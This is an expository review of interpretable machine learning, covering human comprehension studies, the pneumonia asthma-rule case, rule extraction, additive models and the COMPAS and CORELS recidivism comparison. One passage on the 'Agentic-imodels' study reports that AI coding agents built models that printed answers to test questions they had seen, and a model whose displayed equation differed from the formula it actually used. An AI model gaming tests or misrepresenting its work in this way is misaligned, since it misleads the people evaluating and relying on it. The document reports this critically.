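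In the experiment on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each extra line added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly. Defining a new concept, such as "restless" for "tired and hungry", and then using it as a condition added about six seconds. Repeating a condition in several lines had no significant effect on time. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy, probably because people were told to put accuracy before speed and so took longer instead of making more mistakes.

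People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a combination of conditions each time than when the rules gave it a name. This seems to count against Shapiro's method, which names every subproblem, but the result may not carry over to chess players, who already know what a skewer is. The participants in this study had to learn each concept on the spot and needed all of them for every question.

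Questions about changing a fact were the hardest. In the experiment on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer them than to predict a recommendation, and made more mistakes. Loan applicants ask this kind of question when they want to know what would have got them the loan. So a model that people can easily apply to the facts they have may be much less helpful to someone who wants to change the outcome.

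Whether the rules are ordered may also matter. Lage and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Lakkaraju and colleagues in which people described a model's decisions faster and more accurately from an unordered set of rules than from an ordered list, where each rule depends on those above it.

### A test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion

In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues published the first test of Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which requires that people perform better when given what a program has learned than when given only the examples. They defined comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people classify new cases after briefly studying a model.

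In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short logic programs that defined family relations, such as grandparent, under neutral labels such as "p". Students who worked out what "p" meant answered more questions correctly, though being able to answer the questions may also have helped them work out the meaning. Some versions included an intermediate concept equivalent to "parent", which made the longest program, the one for great-grandparents, much shorter. Including this concept did not help students in general, and there was only weak evidence that it helped with great-grandparents.

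The second experiment tested Michie's criterion with 43 students and an invented chemistry problem. The hidden concept had the same structure as "grandparent", and the program Metagol had learned four rules for it from a few examples. Of the 22 students who tried to find the rules from the same examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.8 out of 7 questions correctly. After they read Metagol's rules, their average on a similar test rose to 5.2.

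Practice could explain part of that increase, but a second group that saw the rules without first trying to find them averaged 4.3. The rules therefore met Michie's criterion. The result applies to four short rules and to students who already knew logic and the programming language Prolog. It also doesn't show how much they learned about the concept, since a careful reader can answer such questions by following the rules one step at a time.

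### Which rules people find plausible

*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) separates three properties that people often call interpretability. A model is comprehensible if people make few mistakes when they apply it, justifiable if it agrees with what they already know, and plausible if they accept it as an explanation. For example, a rule that temperatures rise on odd-numbered days is comprehensible but not plausible.

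In a study of plausibility, 390 people in the United States, Britain and Canada made 2,958 judgments. In the experiment on rule length, participants chose between a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. Two rules learned from data on mushrooms illustrate the difference in length. One classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it has a foul odor. The other does so if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruises, a single ring and a silky stalk. Each covers about 2,200 poisonous mushrooms and no edible ones.

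Participants did not prefer shorter rules in any of the four subjects tested. They tended to prefer longer ones for mushrooms (a correlation of 0.37 between length and preference) and for the quality of life in cities (0.20). For traffic accidents and films, length made no significant difference. Part of the preference may come from misreading "and" as "or", since some people take "friends and colleagues" to include anyone who is either. When the researchers excluded participants who misread "and", the preference disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, with a correlation of 0.28.

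One reason to prefer longer rules is that they can describe what members of a class are like. A short rule, such as AQ's first description of purple seed stain, often contains only what separates one class from the others. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite a 1993 study in which medical experts rejected the rules from a decision tree as too short. In another study they discuss, students found larger models more comprehensible when they knew the subject and smaller ones when they did not. Prior knowledge could account for some of the disagreement about size, but Huysmans and colleagues did not report how much their students knew about the subject.

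How plausible people find a rule is a poor guide to how well the data support it. In a further experiment on films, participants saw how many cases each rule covered and what share of them it got right. A higher share made a rule more convincing, but a larger number of cases did not. In one pair, the first rule was correct for 518 of 995 films (52 percent) and the second for 29 of 55 (53 percent). The second percentage is much less certain because it is based on far fewer films.

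### Whether a readable model helps people catch its mistakes

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), 3,800 participants across four experiments estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model used either eight inputs or just two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some people saw the model's weights and others saw only its prediction. For ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

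In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who could see the two-input model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people with an eight-input black box. On ordinary apartments, they would have done better to follow the model more closely, because its predictions were more accurate than the participants' own estimates.

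The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds 350,000 dollars for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predicted price was far too high. People who saw the model's weights stayed closer to that prediction than people who saw only the prediction. This happened again in a second experiment with prices typical of the whole country.

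Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The weights may have distracted people from the odd layout, and those who had correctly guessed the model's prediction were already thinking of a high price. The other two experiments fit these explanations. When people estimated every price before they saw the model, those who then saw the weights did no worse than the others. A warning about the unusual layout also removed the difference. The participants were laypeople who used a single linear model, and experts or readers of trees might behave differently.

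Readable models can still help people find mistakes. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment by reading the weights and noticing that the model overvalued bathrooms, which would have been harder with a black box. Rudin's case for transparent models is stronger for people who study a model in advance to look for flaws than for people who use it to price one apartment after another.

### Language models as readers

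In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) used language models in place of human readers. They fitted each model to artificial data, printed it as text and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, questions such as what the fitted model would predict for a certain input. Ordinary linear regression passed 69 percent of the main set of 157 tests, and the best small tree, with eight leaves, passed 66 percent. A neural network called TabPFN predicted most accurately but passed only 17 percent. Scores were similar when newer language models answered the questions.

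GPT-4o also had trouble working backwards. In one example, it correctly used a three-input weighted sum to make a prediction but could not find the input that would produce a given output. People had similar difficulty with questions about changing a fact.

The researchers then had AI coding agents invent new types of model that would be both accurate and readable. One of these, HingeEBM, passed 71 percent of the tests and predicted almost as well as TabPFN. However, it prints a simplified linear equation but makes its predictions with a more precise formula, so what looks like a transparent model is partly a post hoc explanation. Some of the other models printed the answers to test questions the agents had seen, and did much worse on new questions. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well such scores reflect what humans can understand.

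### How far the tested sizes are from real models

The largest models that people read in these experiments were a tree with 20 nodes, a set of ten rules and a weighted sum of eight inputs. The ordinary tree that Jo and colleagues trained on German credit records had about 16 times as many nodes as the largest tree tested, and their random forest had about 900 times as many. Together, Shapiro's nine chess trees were also larger than anything tested, but people could read them one at a time.

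For a single case, the gap is smaller for one tree than for a forest. The longest path in Piltaver and colleagues' trees had seven tests, and a path through a balanced tree with thousands of nodes has only about a dozen. To simulate the forest, a person must follow a path through each of its 100 trees and count the votes. If each tree took 18 seconds, the time people took to classify an animal, one applicant would take half an hour, and longer if the paths were longer. Jo and colleagues' network for the same records has 2,100 connections, so at five seconds per multiplication it would take almost three hours. None of these experiments asked people to simulate a forest or a network.

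## Predicting pneumonia deaths with rules, a neural network and an additive model

In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh trained rules, a neural network and several other models on the same hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They hoped doctors could use such a model to decide which patients to treat at home, which is cheaper and more comfortable than hospital care. They decided against using the network because nobody could check what it had learned.

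### Eight models of the same patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11 percent of them died. Medical experts chose 46 input variables, including age, breathing rate, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained eight models on 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

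Because 89 percent of patients survived, a model that predicted survival for everyone would have been 89 percent accurate without distinguishing low-risk patients from high-risk ones. The researchers therefore took the 10 percent of patients with the lowest predicted risk, then the lowest 20 percent, and so on up to 60 percent, and counted the deaths in each group. Among the roughly 30 percent of patients each model ranked lowest in risk, fewer than 1.5 percent died. At every level, the error rates of the eight models were within one percentage point of one another. To show reliably that another model differed from logistic regression, the researchers would have needed at least 27,000 test patients, and more than two million for one comparison.

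The models differed far more in size:

| Model | Input variables | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest logistic regression | 9 | 10 |
| Rule sets (90 to 427 rules) | 35 to 44 | 192 to 1,040 conditions |
| Neural network with 8 hidden neurons | 46 | about 600 |
| Nearest-neighbor model | 46 | 620,362 |

By this count, the average rule set, with 475 conditions, was nearly as large as the network. But a doctor could read each rule separately, while every hidden neuron combined all the inputs.

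In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995), one rule put patients under 23 at low risk if the oxygen pressure in their blood was above 47.5. Another put patients at high risk if their systolic blood pressure was below 60. When rules disagreed about a patient, the program added up the strengths of the rules on each side and chose the side with the larger total. As with the soybean rules, a reader who knew only one rule could not be sure of the program's output.

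The researchers could also give more weight to classifying a patient who died as low-risk than to classifying a survivor as high-risk. When both errors counted equally, the rules classified 98.9 percent of the test patients as low-risk, and 422 of those patients died. When the first error counted 30 times as much, the rules classified 34.9 percent as low-risk, and 15 of those patients died. That death rate, one in a hundred, was about what the doctors considered acceptable. The rules had become much more useful, even though their accuracy over all patients fell from 90 to 45 percent.

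### The asthma rule

On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the program learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, later explained with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than others. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. If doctors had used the rule to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could have missed the treatment that lowered their risk.

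The records covered only patients admitted to hospital. To apply them to home treatment, Cooper and colleagues had to assume that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption was wrong for asthma patients. Testing the models could not reveal the problem, because the asthma patients in the test records had received the same intensive care. A model that had learned the dangerous pattern would score slightly better on those records than one that had not. An experiment that sent patients home at random would have provided the right data, but the researchers ruled it out as unethical.

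Caruana and colleagues were certain that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining without asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns they did not know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially intensive treatment, for instance, a network might have given them a low risk too. Checking the rules could not exclude such patterns, because the more accurate network might have learned some that the rules had missed.

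The team chose logistic regression instead. This model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but the team could see the negative weight and correct the problem by setting it to zero or a positive number.

### How much more accurate the network was

Caruana and colleagues compare the models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They report that the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on the 14,199 patients. The gap was much wider on a second dataset, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

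The second result makes the trade-off between accuracy and readability look larger than it was. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports it in detail. The study used data on 2,287 patients, including some treated at home, to predict death, severe complications or certain emergencies that required intensive care. The best model averaged ten networks with 15,104 weights each and had an AUC of 0.863. A set of 35 rules reached 0.851, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression's final score was 0.774, but it had scored 0.829 with half as many training patients, so the lower score may reflect a poor selection of variables.

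Cooper and colleagues nevertheless argue that even small improvements are valuable. At one setting, the network recommended home treatment for 394 of the 686 test patients, while doctors had treated 280 at home. Five patients in each group had one of the severe outcomes. The researchers estimated that following the network could save the United States about $1.5 billion a year in hospital costs. This estimate assumes that the additional patients would have done as well at home as they did in hospital, and that kind of assumption was wrong for patients with asthma.

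### How Trepan questions a network

Other researchers tried to keep the network and make it readable afterwards. In rule extraction, a program derives rules or a tree that imitates a trained network. Many early methods worked only with certain kinds of network. Trepan, the main contribution of a doctoral thesis by Craven (1996), needs only the network's outputs, so it can imitate any model. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, describe the procedure:

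1. Run all the training cases through the network and replace their recorded outputs with the network's outputs. The tree will then learn to imitate the network, including its mistakes.
2. Start with a tree that consists of a single leaf.
3. Choose the leaf with the most room for improvement. This is the share of cases that reach the leaf, multiplied by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree.
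4. Gather at least 1,000 cases for this leaf. If too few training cases reach it, invent more by drawing random values that satisfy all the tests on the path to the leaf, and run them through the network.
5. Find the best test of a single variable, using a measure related to the entropy in ID3. Then try to improve it by adding conditions, which can produce a test such as "at least two of these three statements are true".
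6. Add a branch for each result of the test. If the network gives nearly all cases on a branch the same output, that branch is finished. Otherwise its leaf can be split later.
7. Return to step 3 until every branch is finished or the tree has 15 tests.

An ordinary decision tree has fewer examples to learn from at each successive level, so its lowest tests are often poor. Trepan avoids this problem by inventing as many cases as it needs and using the network to classify them. However, it models the distribution of each variable separately, so it may invent combinations that never occur, such as a pregnant patient aged 95.

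### Fidelity and what it leaves out

Craven and Shavlik tested Trepan on four tasks. They measured the accuracy of each tree and its fidelity, the percentage of test cases on which it agreed with the network:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 tree accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters, which help to start genes | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
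| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

In every task, Trepan's tree was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. Trepan's trees were also smaller, with about ten tests for protein-coding DNA against 155 for C4.5, but those ten tests contained 36 conditions. Craven and Shavlik judged the trees comprehensible from their size, without asking anyone to read them.

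For promoters, the tree and the network gave different outputs in about one case in seven. There are only two possible outputs, so only one model was right in each of these cases. The accuracy figures imply that the network alone was right in about 9 percent of all cases, and the tree alone in about 6 percent. People who kept the network would have had no valid explanation for any of the cases where the two differed. Using the tree instead would have given them exact explanations but lowered accuracy by three percentage points.

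Fidelity is also an average, so it can be high even when a tree misses a dangerous pattern that affects few people. Suppose a network wrongly gives a low risk to a group that makes up 2 percent of patients. A tree could get the network's output wrong for all of them and still have a fidelity of 98 percent, which is higher than any in the table. A Trepan tree for the pneumonia network would have had only 15 tests for 46 variables, so it might well have left out asthma.

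Researchers still convert opaque medical models into readable ones. *Translation of Black-Box Clinical Prediction Models into Standalone Transparent Nomograms* (2026) does this for heart transplants. A nomogram is a chart that a doctor can use to read off a prediction. A standalone nomogram replaces the original model, so any disagreement between the two reduces accuracy but does not make the explanation wrong.

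### A sum of curves

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that is readable from the start, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It replaces each fixed weight in a weighted sum with a curve, so the risk can stay flat up to a certain age and then rise. The formula is

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted probability of death, p, and g converts it into a score called the log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The constant β₀ is the baseline score. Each fⱼ is the curve for one variable, and each fᵢⱼ is a table of values for a pair of variables, which a program can show as a colored map.

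*Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*, a 2026 study of ground movement, describes how a current version of the method learns its curves. Training starts with the same prediction for every case. The program fits a small tree to the remaining errors using only one variable, and adds a small fraction of that tree's output to the model. It then does the same with the next variable, and so on. Because each tree tests a single variable, the program can add together all the trees for age, however many there are, and draw them as one curve. The trees in a random forest can't be combined this way because they mix many variables.

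After learning the curves, Caruana and colleagues' program ranked all 1,035 possible pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error they could explain, and kept ten. The finished model consisted of 46 curves and ten maps. They also trained models to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of leaving, using 195,901 patients for training and 100,823 for testing. The AUC scores were:

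| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model without pairs | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The table does not include the old neural network, but if it beat logistic regression by 0.02, it would score about 0.86, the same as the additive model. So on these records, a readable model could do about as well as the best opaque ones, although researchers disagree about how often that is true.

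### Reading and editing the curves

To explain a prediction, a reader looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results to the baseline. A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of death of about 10 percent. Being over 85 adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If everything else contributes zero, a patient with both has a score of at least about −0.85, which corresponds to a risk of at least about 30 percent.

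The asthma curve again showed a lower risk. A doctor can delete it or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting a curve does not raise or lower the predictions overall, because the program has already shifted each curve to average zero over the training patients.

The curves also revealed problems the team had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk, possibly because these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the database recorded normal and missing values as zero. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, so the curve in that range was not based on any data.

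The additive model for returns to hospital had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to read in full, so Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms by how much they contributed to one patient's prediction. For a patient with a 93 percent predicted chance of returning, the four largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. Sorting the terms this way helps a doctor understand one patient's prediction, but a dangerous pattern that affected only a few other patients could remain unnoticed among the thousands of terms.

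### What a curve cannot tell a doctor

The asthma curve shows only that asthma goes with fewer deaths, and it would look the same if asthma protected people from pneumonia. Doctors recognized the problem because they already knew that asthma was dangerous and how hospitals treated it. For chest pain, Caruana and colleagues could only suspect a similar cause and recommend investigating further. If treatment had distorted a curve in a direction doctors expected, they would have had little reason to question it.

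The records also don't show what the corrected curve should be. Deleting the asthma curve removes asthma's effect on the predicted risk, which may still be too low for a patient at home. A doctor who redraws the curve has to use medical knowledge or other data to choose how much asthma raises the risk, and cannot confirm that choice with the test records.

Correlated variables also make the model harder to interpret. Suppose two blood measurements always rise together, and a high level of both should add 1 to the score. The model could add 0.5 for each, or add 1.5 for the first and subtract 0.5 for the second. Its predictions would be identical, but the subtraction would make a high level of the second measurement look protective. Caruana and colleagues also warn that curves, like the weights in a weighted sum, can change when someone adds or removes a correlated variable.

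In the pneumonia data, one input is the number of chronic diseases a patient has, and asthma is one of the diseases it counts. A patient with asthma therefore differs from an otherwise identical patient on two curves, and the asthma curve alone shows only part of the effect. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are also inputs. If someone removed asthma and retrained the model, some of asthma's apparent benefit might shift to these variables.

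### Recent additive models in medicine

Some researchers now deliberately look for the effects of treatment in the curves. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (2025) uses additive models built from boosted trees because they can show sudden jumps that smoother methods miss. A jump at a round number may come from a treatment rule, since a patient's biology is unlikely to change abruptly there. Caruana and colleagues had seen a jump in the risk of death at about age 86 and suggested that doctors might be treating patients over 85 differently, but they could not rule out chance.

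Statistical uncertainty is one reason such details are hard to interpret. Caruana and colleagues estimated it by training the pneumonia model 100 times on different samples of the data. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out that such repetition takes a lot of computing, but that without it people can't easily tell which variables matter. Their version of the training procedure averages the trees instead of adding them up, which lets a program calculate a margin of error for each curve directly. These margins can help a doctor dismiss a jump that is probably noise. They would not have exposed the asthma problem, because that pattern was real and more data of the same kind would only have made it look more certain.

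Medical researchers also differ on whether additive models sacrifice accuracy. *Exploring the optimal age for total knee arthroplasty*, which applies an additive model to knee replacements, describes the method's accuracy as comparable to that of random forests. *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score*, which predicts deaths in Ontario, describes the method as trading accuracy for explainability. On the pneumonia records, the additive model was no less accurate than the random forest, but that comparison used a few dozen variables that medical experts had already selected.

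## Predicting reoffending with a short rule list

American courts use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The best-known score, COMPAS, is a black box for a different reason than the pneumonia network. Its calculation is fairly ordinary, but its owner keeps it secret. Researchers looking for a transparent alternative found that three short rules were about as accurate.

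### A secret formula

The company Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). The software uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score the defendant from 1 to 10 on several kinds of risk.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, describe what the company has published. COMPAS turns 137 questionnaire variables into a few subscales, then adds up the subscales and two ages, each multiplied by a weight. For violent crime, the formula is

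score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocation and education + w₅ × history of noncompliance

This is a weighted sum, like the one in the lending example. Experts designed it without a standard learning algorithm. But the company does not disclose the weights or how the answers produce the subscales. Rudin concludes from the documentation that COMPAS would be interpretable if the company published the model.

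The secrecy led to a legal challenge in the Wisconsin Supreme Court, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, and COMPAS rated him high-risk on all three of its scales. The judge cited the score as one reason for refusing probation, although the report containing the score included a warning against using scores to decide whether someone goes to prison. An expert witness testified that judges did not know whether COMPAS compared defendants with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

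The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, within limits. Defendants can challenge their scores but not how COMPAS calculates them (Wisconsin State Public Defender, *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing*, 2016). Officials must also warn judges that the method is secret and that nobody has validated it in Wisconsin (Today's General Counsel, *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*). The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*). The Blavatnik School of Government's *United States of America*, which covers events up to 2025, lists COMPAS among the tools that courts use.

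Secrecy also makes it hard to check whether the score is fair. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), published by the news organization ProPublica, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Part of the evidence was a regression model that approximated the scores. In that model, being Black raised a person's score even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history.

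Rudin, Wang and Coker objected that the regression assumed a straight-line relationship between age and the score. To test this, they looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier arrests. The lowest general score fell by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 per year after 50, whereas the published formula implied a straight line. After subtracting this curve, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

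Their reconstruction is also uncertain because they had no data on the 22 questions about work, education and drug use. Both sides relied on post hoc explanations of a formula the company could have published.

### Three rules for the same people

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used ProPublica's records from Broward County, Florida. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46 percent faced a new criminal charge within two years of their COMPAS assessment. The researchers' program, CORELS, learned rule lists from age, sex and criminal history. They ran it ten times, testing each list on a different tenth of the people. In seven runs, it produced this list or a very similar one:

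1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. If the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offenses, predict a new charge.
3. If the person has more than three prior offenses, predict a new charge.

If no rule applies, the list predicts no new charge. In the other three runs, an additional rule covered people aged 23 to 25 with two or three prior offenses.

The lists were correct for 66.5 percent of the test cases on average. COMPAS was correct for 66.0 percent, with any score of 5 or more treated as a prediction of a new charge. This difference is negligible because each method's accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test groups. Eight other learning methods, including random forests, did not differ significantly from CORELS in accuracy either.

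All these models were wrong about roughly a third of the people. Predicting that no one would face a new charge would have been right 54 percent of the time. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) found that COMPAS's predictions of reoffending were right 61 percent of the time, but its predictions of violent reoffending were right only 20 percent.

Clerical mistakes are also less likely with a short list. If each of 130 answers has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one error. If the only entries are age, sex and prior offenses, the figure is about 3 percent.

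### How CORELS finds the best list

ID3 and AQ build a model step by step, without testing whether different early choices would have produced a better one. CORELS searches for the best possible rule list. For the Florida data, it had about 122 candidate conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 25 billion ways to choose and order five of them, so the program cannot try every list.

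It looks for the list with the lowest value of

objective = share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The penalty λ is the improvement in accuracy needed to justify an additional rule. Suppose there are 1,000 training cases and λ is 0.005, the value used for the Florida lists. A three-rule list that misclassifies 335 people has an objective of 0.335 + 0.015 = 0.350. Adding a fourth rule that corrects four of these errors raises the objective to 0.331 + 0.020 = 0.351, so the shorter list is better. The longer list is better if the fourth rule corrects eight errors, because the objective then falls to 0.347.

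CORELS builds lists from the top and uses several mathematical bounds to discard unpromising ones early:

- **Errors so far:** Later rules cannot change the output for anyone an earlier rule already covers. Suppose the best complete list so far has an objective of 0.350, and the first two rules of another list misclassify 342 people. Every list that begins with those two rules will have an objective of at least 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352, so the program discards them all.
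- **The next penalty:** If the rules so far already guarantee an objective of at least 0.346, adding another rule will raise this minimum to 0.351. The program therefore doesn't extend the list.
- **Useful rules:** Each rule in the best list must correctly classify at least a share λ of the cases, or five people out of 1,000.
- **Order:** If two partial lists contain the same conditions in a different order, the program keeps only the better one.
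- **Unavoidable errors:** If ten people have identical inputs and four of them faced a new charge, any model will misclassify at least four of the ten.

The last bound was the most important for the Florida data. Without it, the program used about 250 gigabytes of memory and had not finished after two hours. With all the bounds, it typically found the best list in about a second and took about a minute to rule out the others. It evaluated about 26 million partial lists, none with more than five rules.

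When no candidates remain, CORELS has a certificate of optimality, a proof that no list made from these conditions has a lower objective on the training data. If a step-by-step method produces a poor list, its developers cannot tell whether the search failed or no short list would work. The certificate rules out a failed search. It does not guarantee accuracy on new cases, and a model with other inputs might still do better.

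Longer lists are much harder to certify. On a set of police searches in New York, CORELS took 0.6 seconds with a penalty of 0.04 and produced a list of two rules. With a penalty of 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and produced lists of six to ten rules.

*Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) notes that rule lists can express more than decision trees of the same size, so they can be more compact. But similar searches exist for other transparent models. GOSDT finds provably optimal trees for inputs with two possible values, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* describes its trees as smaller than those that step-by-step methods produce, with competitive accuracy. RiskSLIM, which Rudin describes, finds short scoring systems with whole-number points. One such system predicts rearrest within three years. It adds a point for being aged 18 to 24, subtracts one for being 40 or older, and has three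 more items about earlier arrests. The total ranges from −1, a predicted risk of 11.9 percent, to 4, a predicted risk of 95.3 percent.

### Rudin's case for transparent models

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and others making high-stakes decisions should use transparent models instead of black boxes with post hoc explanations. Such explanations can be wrong about the model, and people often have to combine a prediction with facts the model does not use. For example, COMPAS does not take into account the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who read the three rules would see immediately that they do not include it.

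Rudin also thinks companies have the wrong incentives. They can charge for a secret model but not for three published rules, and they do not suffer the consequences when a wrong score keeps someone in prison. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate transparent model exists. A weaker proposal would require organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate transparent methods are on the same task.

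Supporters of secrecy argue that it rewards companies for research and prevents people from manipulating their scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker acknowledge that COMPAS took years of work, but note that academics have developed equally accurate models without charging courts. People could hardly manipulate the three rules, since they cannot change their age or criminal history to get a better prediction.

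Rudin uses the idea of a Rashomon set to explain why accurate simple models might exist for many tasks. A Rashomon set contains all models whose accuracy on some data is close to the best available. Limited data is often not enough to distinguish between many different models, so the set can be large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin offers this as a plausible argument, not as a proof that every task has an accurate simple model. As evidence, Rudin notes that very different learning methods often perform about equally well on the same data.

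The Florida models are an example. When Angelino and colleagues allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offenses, it learned two rules, which predict a new charge for people with more than three prior offenses and for people under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS. But for a 19-year-old man with no prior offenses, the two-rule list predicts no new charge, while the three-rule list predicts one. Rudin considers it useful to have different models with similar accuracy because experts can choose the one that makes most sense to them. However, the outcome for the 19-year-old may depend on that choice, which accuracy alone cannot justify.

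### Noise, images and fairness

The tie in Florida may partly be due to how hard crime is to predict. Many people with the same age, sex and record had different outcomes, and no model can separate them without more information. Angelino and colleagues accept that current justice data do not support highly accurate predictions. When there is little left to learn, a complex model can't do much better than a simple one. In Shapiro's chess endgame, by contrast, every position had a definite answer, and the correct model was much longer than three rules.

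Short rules also suited this problem because inputs such as age and prior offenses are meaningful on their own, unlike single pixels. For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are based on. They show which parts matched, but a person cannot tell from the matches what the network has learned to count as similar.

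Transparency also does not make a model fair. Among people who faced no new charge, both COMPAS and the CORELS lists were more likely to predict a new charge for Black defendants than for white defendants. CORELS did not use race in its rules, even when race was available as an input. But on average, Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded crimes (4.4 compared with 2.6 for white defendants). Rudin, Wang and Coker found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

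Researchers still disagree about what these error rates mean. Northpointe rejected the accusation of bias and used a different definition of fairness. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction* (2020) argues that later work did not support ProPublica's findings, but that the case revealed problems with secret scores, such as the difficulty of checking their inputs. People can at least read the three rules and debate, for example, whether it is acceptable to treat a young man as high-risk because of his age and sex.

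### Accuracy on other tables

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 transparent methods on 216 real datasets. The best methods for predicting numbers were additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data. For predicting one of two classes, as in the Florida task, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's properties were little help in predicting which method would do best on it. Methods that search for especially small models took much longer to train.

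This study compared only transparent methods, so it cannot show how much accuracy people lose by avoiding opaque ones. But it cites a comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, focused on additive models, as strong evidence against a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Networks pretrained for tables are a newer challenge to that view. Developers train a model such as TabPFN once, on a huge number of artificial tables. It then takes the training cases of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing outputs without further training. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, TabPFN was the most accurate model, and the more readable HingeEBM was nearly as accurate. Opaque models may therefore be slightly more accurate on typical tables. Whether that difference matters depends on the task. Angelino and colleagues could not detect one on the Florida data.

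### Language models that write readable models

Ordinary rules and trees do poorly on text because people can express the same idea in many ways. A tree that sorts film reviews by whether they contain "great acting" would miss reviews that say "superb performances". *Explaining text data by bridging interpretable models and LLMs* describes several ways to use a language model to fix this.

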